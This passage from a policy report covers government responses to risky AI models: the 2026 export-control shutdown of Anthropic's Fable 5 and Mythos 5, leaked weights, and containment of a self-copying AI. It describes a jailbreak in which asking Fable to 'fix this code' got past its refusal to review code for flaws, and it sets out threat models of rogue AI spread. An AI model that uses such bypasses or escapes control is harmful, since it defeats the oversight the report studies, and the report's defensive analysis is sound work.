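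The hardest case to check is when a developer has trained a model on its agents' records, because a secret in them can end up in the weights, where nobody can search for it as they would in a document. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that a language model can repeat names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training text, sometimes even when they appeared in only one document. Investigators can confirm that a secret is there by prompting the model to repeat it, but if they fail, someone with better prompts may still succeed. Retraining the model without the data is expensive and doesn't remove the secret from copies of the old weights that other people already have.

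When a company confirms that it has deleted the data, officials should ask which copies it means. They should also be careful not to request deletion too soon, because the records are the best evidence of what the agent read. They should first ask the developer to preserve the records unchanged, stop using them for training and restrict who can see them. The developer can delete them once investigators have a secure copy.

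A developer may have a nearly complete record of every file its agent opened and every command it gave, whereas a human hacker leaves only traces on other people's machines. If the developer is honest and kept the record out of the agent's reach, a damage assessment could be much more precise than it was after the SolarWinds hack. If the agent was running on a stolen copy of a model, the thief, not the developer, has the record.

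### The claim about Mythos and classified systems

In June 2026 the United States briefly appeared to need the largest damage assessment in its history. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on 11 June that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. *The Economist* repeated the remark, and within days people on social media were claiming that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

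Mythos had not reached sensitive data. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had been testing government systems together, and that Mythos had found weaknesses in highly sensitive ones within hours. The official added that this didn't mean the model could exploit those weaknesses in the same time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

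According to Warner, the model got inside almost every system, while the official said it found possible ways into some of them. This is much like the difference between "opened" and "reachable". Both accounts could be partly right, since the testers may have used the weaknesses later. But the official's account is the better guide, even though it is anonymous, because the official was describing how the test worked, while Warner was passing on a conversation as he argued for compulsory testing of new models.

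Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, similarly said that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. He said the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted not adding caveats to the article. Mythos Preview's results on Britain's simulated networks that spring make a serious finding believable, but they don't show what happened on real networks.

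The evidence suggests that the test was separate from the export order that the administration issued on 12 June, the day after Warner spoke, but some reports added to the confusion by connecting the two. SC Media's *Senate testimony alleges AI model breached NSA systems in hours* described a jailbreak that had let Mythos into the classified systems and so led to the order. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026) traces the claim about classified systems to one remark relayed secondhand in a Senate hearing, and the official who spoke to the Associated Press described a test that Anthropic and the agencies had carried out together. The order followed a concern about a potential security issue, which Anthropic didn't think justified it. Government testers also didn't need a jailbreak to get access. Axios had reported in April that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview, well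 before the release of the models that the order named.

Virtual Uncle, a personal blog, argues that the real reason for the order was the model's hacking ability, not the jailbreak. Officials who had heard about the test may well have been quicker to worry about a jailbreak, but that wouldn't mean anyone had used the jailbreak against classified systems.

An authorised test doesn't count as an unauthorised disclosure, so the directive wouldn't normally require a damage assessment. Officials would still need to know who has copies of the list of unrepaired weaknesses in classified systems, because the list is itself a valuable secret. The answer depends largely on whether the model ran on the government's machines or Anthropic's, which nobody has said publicly. More importantly, if Mythos could find these weaknesses in hours, a foreign intelligence service with more time may have found some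 of them already. The agencies should search old logs for signs that someone used each weakness before the test. If they find none, how reassuring that is would again depend on how far back the logs go.

### When officials hand over the data themselves

Officials can also reveal secrets to an AI system by typing them in. This is most likely just after the release of an impressive new model, when people are curious and their employers haven't yet made rules. If the model is a hosted one from a rival country, the text goes straight to a company that the rival's government can pressure.

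Governments faced this problem when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The release shocked financial markets and Washington, and millions of people downloaded the free app. DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that it stored users' data in China. At the end of the month, Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. DeepSeek closed it quickly after Wiz got in touch. Until then, people outside Chinese intelligence could also have read the chats of the few users whose data was in it.

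Privacy regulators acted first. Italy's regulator asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored the data. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January, the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea suspended new downloads in February. Its regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to a cloud company linked to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful.

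Governments also protected their own data by keeping the service off official devices. Taiwan, Australia, Texas and the US Navy did so within about two weeks of the release, and the Czech government followed in July.

South Korea let downloads resume in April 2025, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy and promised to correct the transfers. But restrictions on official use became firmer, at least in the United States, where Congress included a Pentagon ban in the defence policy law it passed in December. This difference makes sense because a company can add a missing consent form but can't promise that its own government will never demand the data.

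None of these findings showed that Chinese intelligence had read an official's prompts. The privacy regulators were investigating what happened to ordinary users' data, and a foreign regulator would be unlikely to detect a secret request from Beijing. The case for the bans on official use is that officials lost very little, since they had other models to use, while the possible harm was large.

Despite the bans, an official can still use the app on a personal phone, where no agency log will record it. A ban that names one company also doesn't cover the next Chinese model, so a rule against every hosted service an agency hasn't approved would work better. Such a rule needn't cover open-weight models running on an agency's own machines, because the text stays there unless the software around the model can send it elsewhere. Hugging Face ran a Chinese model on its own machines in July.

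If an agency learns that staff have used a foreign AI service, it can skip most of the search for evidence of copying, because staff sent the text to the company themselves. Network records may show who connected to the service and when, but often not what they typed. The agency will have to ask them, and it will get better answers if it promises not to punish people who come forward promptly. It can then replace any passwords they entered, warn the owners of any documents they pasted in, and assume that the company still has the rest of what they submitted.

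## Restricting a system its developer still controls

Barring officials from using a foreign chatbot protects a government's own data but leaves the chatbot available to everyone else. When a domestic company develops and hosts a model itself, the government can also order the company to switch it off. The United States first did this in June 2026, to two of Anthropic's models, and reversed the decision 18 days later.

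### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic offered it only to a few partners for defensive work (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). These partners belonged to Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access so that they can find and repair weaknesses in software.

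Officials knew about the launch in advance. The US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards beforehand, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and that nobody had objected.

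Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they suggested he speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day, but also stressed a wider concern about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. The White House asked the NSA for its view, and the agency replied that Fable's safeguards could be stripped away, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

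An Anthropic source said the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details. Officials say they had been trying to persuade the company since early that day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information, and Bessent replied that Amodei was making a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that President Trump personally authorised the restriction.

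The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. He required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report published in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

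Americans could legally have kept using both models. But the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged on. So by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access to both models worldwide. Its older models stayed available.

Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. The exemption included foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. It did not cover Fable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and users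 regained access to Fable the next day.

Lutnick's final letter mentions Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no hearing or appeal, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer suing over the order, so it had a reason to stress these gaps.

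### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The administration believed that Fable's safeguards had failed and that Anthropic wasn't taking this seriously. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said publicly that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted reluctantly. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites officials who said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

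Another official gave a different reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. Mythos had succeeded quickly in the government's own tests, so officials had good reason to want a delay even if they thought the jailbreak was only moderately serious.

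Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic over its choice of partners. They had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Other reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such link. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

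Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor, known flaws. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness, so the company argued that recalling models on this basis would stop nearly all new releases.

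Anthropic's later tests support much of this. Three other models, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable finding. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but responded when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and thinks no developer could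 block it without making the model worse at repairing software.

However, weaker models could find these flaws because the flaws were easy. The tests don't show what would happen if a request to fix much harder code got past the safeguards. Fable might then find flaws that weaker models miss. Moussouris's own argument adds to this concern, since a model that can repair a flaw has usually found it first. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed none of the abilities that make Mythos unusual. The NSA may have had broader evidence that the safeguards could fail, but it hasn't published any. On the public evidence, the government had good grounds to ask for an urgent fix but much weaker grounds for a worldwide shutdown within hours.

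Many people suspected that dislike of Anthropic was another motive for the June order. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that in August a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in that dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection, and the government also restricted a model from OpenAI two weeks after it acted against Anthropic, even though OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House. Dislike of Anthropic may have made officials less patient, but it probably doesn't explain the whole decision.

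### The letter and the law behind it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Under American export rules, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send one to notify a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. Commerce had never before used such a letter to cut off all foreigners, though it has often sent them to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about specific Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

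The letter cites section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia. It also cites section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

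Neither fits the order well. A Chinese intelligence service would like a model that is very good at hacking, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that this concern had a factual basis. But that is a reason to keep the model from China, and the order also applied to a Canadian accountant. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the 2018 law requires. They also asked what evidence the department had and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

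### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model's weights stay on the developer's machines and only text crosses the border. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

Weights are the easiest case for control, because anyone who has them has the technology itself. A control on weights would apply to the foreign engineers at Anthropic who work with them, but not to ordinary users. It could also stop some of the people best able to repair the safeguards from repairing them.

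To apply export rules to ordinary users, the government has to treat access itself as an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States does count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never see Fable's weights, design or source code, and that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also said that using software remotely isn't an export when no technology or source code is transferred.

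In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House seems to have read the law the same way, since the bill would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power.

The government's best reply is that a rival may eventually get part of the technology through distillation, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. Anthropic would find this awkward to dispute, since it has often warned that Chinese laboratories use distillation.

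The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from them. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make a finished program a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation may be more practical than reverse-engineering a large program. But distillation takes an enormous number of questions, which is a reason to limit bulk use and check who large customers are, and doesn't explain why one foreign user with ten questions needs a licence.

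Rozenshtein also suggests that individual answers might count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. This would avoid the question of what counts as a release, because the user receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter named the models and didn't identify any dangerous answers or controlled items.

Lawyers disagreed about how much this weakened the government's legal position. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems closer to the truth, at least for ordinary users. Mayer Brown suggests that in future BIS could define the worrying abilities and publish a temporary control on any model that has them. Every developer would then know the threshold, though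 BIS would still need to show that it has power over remote access.

No court has ruled on whether the government had the power to issue the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable, sued on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order as beyond the government's powers. It argued, among other things, that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which one emergency-powers law protects from controls. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers noted on 31 July in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government never had to defend its reading of the law before a judge, and it can issue a similar order again. Future challenges may also end without a ruling if officials lift each order before a court decides.

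### Milder ways to limit a release

Anthropic had already taken a gentler approach in April. It decided that Mythos Preview was too good at finding software flaws for general release, so it gave the model first to 12 technology and financial companies. It then added about 40 more American software companies in consultation with security agencies. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

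Limited access is still hard to enforce. People without permission reportedly got into Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic also kept adding partners, and each one meant more accounts to steal or misuse. But the company could close an account as soon as it learned of a problem, without cutting off everyone else.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners. The government had requested the limited release and knew who the partners were. OpenAI called it a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks, and warned that such reviews weren't sustainable. The company was under no order to comply, but two weeks earlier the government had shut down a competitor's best models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) also says that the threat of immediate export controls backs the voluntary scheme in the June executive order. One person familiar with the Anthropic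 case predicted to Axios that companies would no longer "screw with the White House".

| Restriction in 2026 | Who could use the model | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April | 12 partners at first, then a growing list | None; Anthropic's own decision |
| Fable 5, 12 to 30 June | Nobody | Licence requirement, with penalties |
| Mythos 5, 26 to 30 June | More than 100 approved American institutions | Exemption from the licence requirement |
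| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | About 20 partners at first | None; a government request |

The limited releases did less damage mainly because they came before anyone depended on the models. Customers had already built products on Fable when Anthropic suspended access to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to look for tools that call the models automatically, since staff may not know which model a sales or coding program uses.

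The government could also have asked Anthropic to block one kind of request while officials investigated, which is roughly how the dispute ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which now blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and those then go to an older model. Training the classifier, agreeing on it and lifting the order took more than two weeks, so this option wasn't immediately available on 12 June. But officials could have let the vetted users of Mythos 5 continue in the meantime. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable was little evidence of the risk from those users.

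### Powers in Europe and China, and bills in Congress

The European Union has a clearer legal basis for such an order. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a month after the Fable dispute ended. It can fine a developer that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

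The Commission may evaluate the model and talk to the developer first, and a developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. These steps would protect a company much better than Anthropic was protected, but they would probably take longer than an afternoon. A withdrawal would also apply only to the European market. If an American company refused to change its model for the rest of the world, Europeans would lose access while attackers elsewhere could still use it.

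Since August 2023, China has required developers to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. In practice, this amounts to an approval system. Checking services before launch avoids taking away a product that people already use, but the checks concentrate on content, so a model could give acceptable answers about politics and still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

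In the United States, the Remote Access Security Act is the bill most relevant to the June order. It went to the Senate Banking Committee after the House vote and was still pending at the end of June. The bill mainly targets China's use of American chips through cloud services, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that it could also affect how BIS interprets its powers over remote access to AI models. If the bill becomes law, it would greatly strengthen the government's weakest argument in June, even though Congress would not have decided when a model is dangerous enough to switch off.

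The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, comes closer to a licence. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, and fine them at least $1 million a day if they released a system without doing so. It would cover careless developers who can ignore the current voluntary scheme.

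Both bills will lapse if they haven't passed by early January 2027, when the Congress elected in November takes over, and their supporters would then have to start again. Anthropic itself wants a law. Days before the shutdown, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find too dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who does the assessment, how much proof they need and whether a developer can appeal before a blocking order takes effect.

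### What a shutdown can and can't do

The June order took both models offline about nine hours after the government's first demand by phone, and less than five hours after the letter. Few other measures against an AI system could work as quickly, which is the main reason to keep some power of this kind. But the order worked because Anthropic obeyed it. Anthropic also took down the copies that customers reached through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a less cooperative developer could have greatly delayed that step.

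Defenders using Mythos 5 to find flaws in important software also had to stop for two weeks, and partners outside the United States waited longer because the first exemption covered only American institutions. More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unrepaired during the pause, so the size of this harm is unknown. Attackers who had been using Fable also lost access, but both they and the defenders could switch to other models.

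European officials were frustrated to find that they depended on decisions in Washington. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, which seems right, since it cut off Americans too. But a foreign bank that loses a service has much the same problem whatever the motive. William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls push buyers towards foreign suppliers, as happened with satellites and encryption. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot released capable open-weight models at almost the same time as the order, according to NCUSCR's *Open or Closed*. One short shutdown probably won't make many customers switch suppliers, but repeated shutdowns could.

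A government could do less of this damage by deciding in advance how much evidence a shutdown requires. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started to draft a scale for jailbreaks. The current proposal would rate jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easily someone else could find them. Amazon's technique would score low on added capability, according to Anthropic's evidence, and fairly low on ease of use because it takes many manual steps. It might score high on ease of discovery, since a programmer could type "fix this code" without intending a jailbreak. The companies have an interest in a high threshold, so CAISI or another public body should do the scoring in serious cases. Even a rough score would have given both sides something specific to argue about on 12 June.

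Nine hours is too long when an agent is already attacking someone, so the developer has to be able to stop it without waiting for a letter. OpenAI now has staff pause suspicious activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

People who had used Fable to find flaws or write attacks during its three days of public access still had the results after the shutdown. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days, so investigators could search those records for people who had used Amazon's technique and warn the owners of the affected software, which would have been useful whether or not the models stayed online. An order to one American company does not affect foreign developers' models, stolen weights, or open-weight models such as Kimi K2.7, which could find the same flaws as Fable and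 stayed available throughout.

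## Containing a system nobody controls

When someone posts a model's weights on the internet, or a system starts copying itself from machine to machine, a government can no longer order a company to switch the system off. Officials can try to delete the copies or protect whatever the copies might attack. Protection is usually the only realistic choice for leaked weights, but a self-spreading system would call for both.

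### Leaked weights

The best-known leak involved LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people who download a file share pieces of it with one another.

Meta sent takedown notices, which are complaints that a website is carrying material without the owner's permission. Most large sites comply quickly, and GitHub removed a program for downloading the weights after receiving one. The notices made LLaMA harder to find, but no central website held the torrent, and people who already had the files kept them. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. In July Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

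Takedown notices are still worth sending, especially in the first hours, when few people have the complete files and removing one link may prevent many downloads. But they usually rely on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects weights, since a computer produces them. Criminals and foreign intelligence services will ignore the notices. LLaMA was a weak model by today's standards, so its spread did little known harm. A leaked model that could hack as well as GPT-6.2 Astra would be far more dangerous.

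Defenders can still patch the software that such a model would attack, which means installing repairs for known flaws. They can also harden it, making attacks more difficult even where flaws remain, for example by turning off features nobody needs or separating an office network from the machines that run a power station. Defenders can run the leaked model too, so its developer or a government testing centre can use it to find flaws in important software and report them to the people who can repair them.

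Repairs often arrive late. In March 2026 the security company Mandiant said that patches came out an average of seven days after attackers had working exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Even a finished patch takes time to reach users. In mid-October, programmers fixed a serious flaw in the core of Linux, the operating system on most servers. On 31 October, the makers of Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most widely used versions of Linux, still listed them as vulnerable, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Meanwhile, administrators could turn off the affected feature or block the unusual traffic the attack needed. This hardening matters most in the first days after a leak, before patches exist.

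Patching software doesn't stop people from using a model to make biological weapons. The equivalent defense is to control the materials and machines they would need. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests monitoring bioengineering equipment. That would take years to set up, so a government would have to start before a leak.

### The patch clearinghouse

The June executive order also set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The order put the Treasury in charge and made participation voluntary for AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep people from scanning the same software twice, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

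The clearinghouse opened in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said it was already collecting and ranking flaws, but officials would not name the companies involved (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). In August, CISA and the Treasury launched software that screens incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that pass go to VINCE, an existing system for telling software makers about flaws before they become public. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes the software as a supplement to companies' existing work.

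Security specialists who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive in August doubted that Gold Eagle could do much of this. Katie Moussouris, who had reviewed Amazon's jailbreak paper in June, said the Carnegie Mellon University group that handles VINCE's reports had too little money for analysts. Without more money, reports might wait weeks or months. Most people who find a flaw will also keep reporting it directly to the software's makers. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in and would rather it rebuilt CISA's staff and relationships with infrastructure operators.

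Private efforts are larger. IBM and Red Hat have put $5 billion and 20,000 engineers into their project, Lightwell. It has repaired more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java software since June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. Its engineers also adapt repairs to older versions of programs, which many companies can't easily replace.

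But Lightwell serves paying customers first, and a small water company may not be one. The government also knows more than most companies about which targets foreign hackers are after. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thought the government had a very important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. After a leak, this would probably be Gold Eagle's most useful job. It could tell power and water operators which few repairs to make that week, and how to protect industrial machines they can't patch.

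A central list of unrepaired flaws is also an obvious target for thieves. Moussouris asked why hackers would bother with a thousand separate software projects if they could find everything in one place. Gold Eagle could reduce this risk by deleting the technical details once the software maker has them. Patching too quickly is another risk, and rushed patches contributed to this autumn's outages. After a leak, officials will have to decide which systems need patches before those patches can be properly tested.

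### How fast removal has to be

Patching also slows a self-spreading system by leaving it fewer machines to enter. But responders still have to remove running copies faster than new ones appear.

Suppose the number of copies grows by 10% a day and defenders remove 8% of them a day. If there are 1,000 copies in the morning, there will be 1,100 by the evening. Defenders remove 88 of those, which leaves 1,012, still more than in the morning. At this rate the number of copies doubles in about 58 days.

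If *g* is the daily growth rate and *r* is the share of copies that defenders remove each day, the number of copies is multiplied by (1 + *g*)(1 − *r*) every day. The number shrinks only if *r* is greater than *g*/(1 + *g*). If copies grow by 10% a day, defenders have to remove more than 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%, of them each day.

| Share of copies removed each day | Daily change in the number of copies | Result |
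|---|---|---|
| 0% | +10% | Doubles in 7 days |
| 8% | +1.2% | Doubles in 58 days |
| 9.1% | None | Stays the same |
| 12% | −3.2% | Halves in 21 days |
| 20% | −12% | Halves in 5 days |

Small improvements therefore matter a great deal near the break-even point. If patching cut growth from 10% to 5% a day, the same 8% removal rate would halve the number of copies in about 20 days. Delay matters too, because at 10% growth a week without removal nearly doubles the number of copies.

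The 10% is only an illustration. As far as anyone has reported, AI models have copied themselves only in laboratory tests, and nobody has measured how fast one could spread across the real internet. Growth would probably slow as the system ran out of machines with suitable chips, and removal would probably become harder once defenders had dealt with the copies that were easiest to find.

### The ladder of measures

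Governments could respond with anything from deleting individual copies of the system to setting off nuclear weapons in space. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines an AI built to hunt the system, a global internet shutdown and a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer chose options that the United States might be able to use alone, quickly and with worldwide effect, so he left out local measures. The entries below for the three milder measures are rougher and draw on experience with ordinary malicious software.

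| Measure | Reach | Time needed | Harm to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing copies from infected machines | One machine, or many in one country under a court order | Days to years | Slight, if the removal tool works properly |
| Refusal of service by cloud providers | Each provider's own customers | Perhaps hours, once the provider can recognise the system | Some innocent customers lose service |
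| Cutting off networks | A building, a company or a country | Minutes for a building; much longer for an unprepared country | Lost communications, payments and deliveries |
| An AI built to hunt the system | Possibly worldwide | Unknown, because the tool is still hypothetical | Damaged computers, and perhaps a second AI out of control |
| Internet shutdown | Much of the world, but never all of it | About a day, if officials disable the system of website names | Severe damage to the economy and public services |
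| High-altitude nuclear pulse | Strong effects over about 100,000 square kilometres per detonation | Unknown, because detonations need gaps between them | Ruined power grids and possibly nuclear war |

### Removal and the Conficker worm

The Conficker worm shows how hard removal can be even when the whole security industry is trying. A worm is a program that spreads between computers without anyone opening a file. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. In January 2009, about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch, according to an estimate quoted in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the Department of Homeland Security.

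Each computer infected with the Conficker worm tried to contact 250 internet addresses a day for new instructions. The worm generated the addresses by a formula, so its author needed to register only one of them to send orders to every infected machine. Security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a working group, which worked out the upcoming addresses and registered or blocked them first. The author then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. The group had less than three weeks to arrange the blocking with more than 100 countries, and it largely succeeded. The containment effort lasted nearly a year, according to ICANN (2010), the body that coordinates internet addresses.

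Cleaning the machines went much worse, and the worm was still on millions of them when The Rendon Group wrote its study. "The operation was a complete success, but the patient died", the working group's chairman, Rodney Joffe, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*.

Even the success is a little uncertain, because the study relied on interviews with 15 of the group's own members and nobody knows what Conficker's author meant to do with the infected machines. Blocking worked because Conficker depended on instructions from outside, but an AI agent that makes its own decisions could carry on without them.

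Conficker's clean-up would have been far too slow to contain the system in the example. A campaign that halved the number of infected machines in a year would remove only about 0.2% of them a day, and the example requires 9.1%. But Conficker could run on almost any Windows computer, while a capable AI model needs expensive chips. The owners of those chips are fewer and easier to reach than the owners of home computers, and most would want the system removed. The worst case would be a model small enough to run on ordinary computers.

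### Court-approved removal by the FBI

A court can let the FBI remove malicious software from people's computers when the owners don't act, sometimes before the owners know it is there. Since 2016, federal rules have allowed one judge to approve such an operation on computers in many parts of the United States at once.

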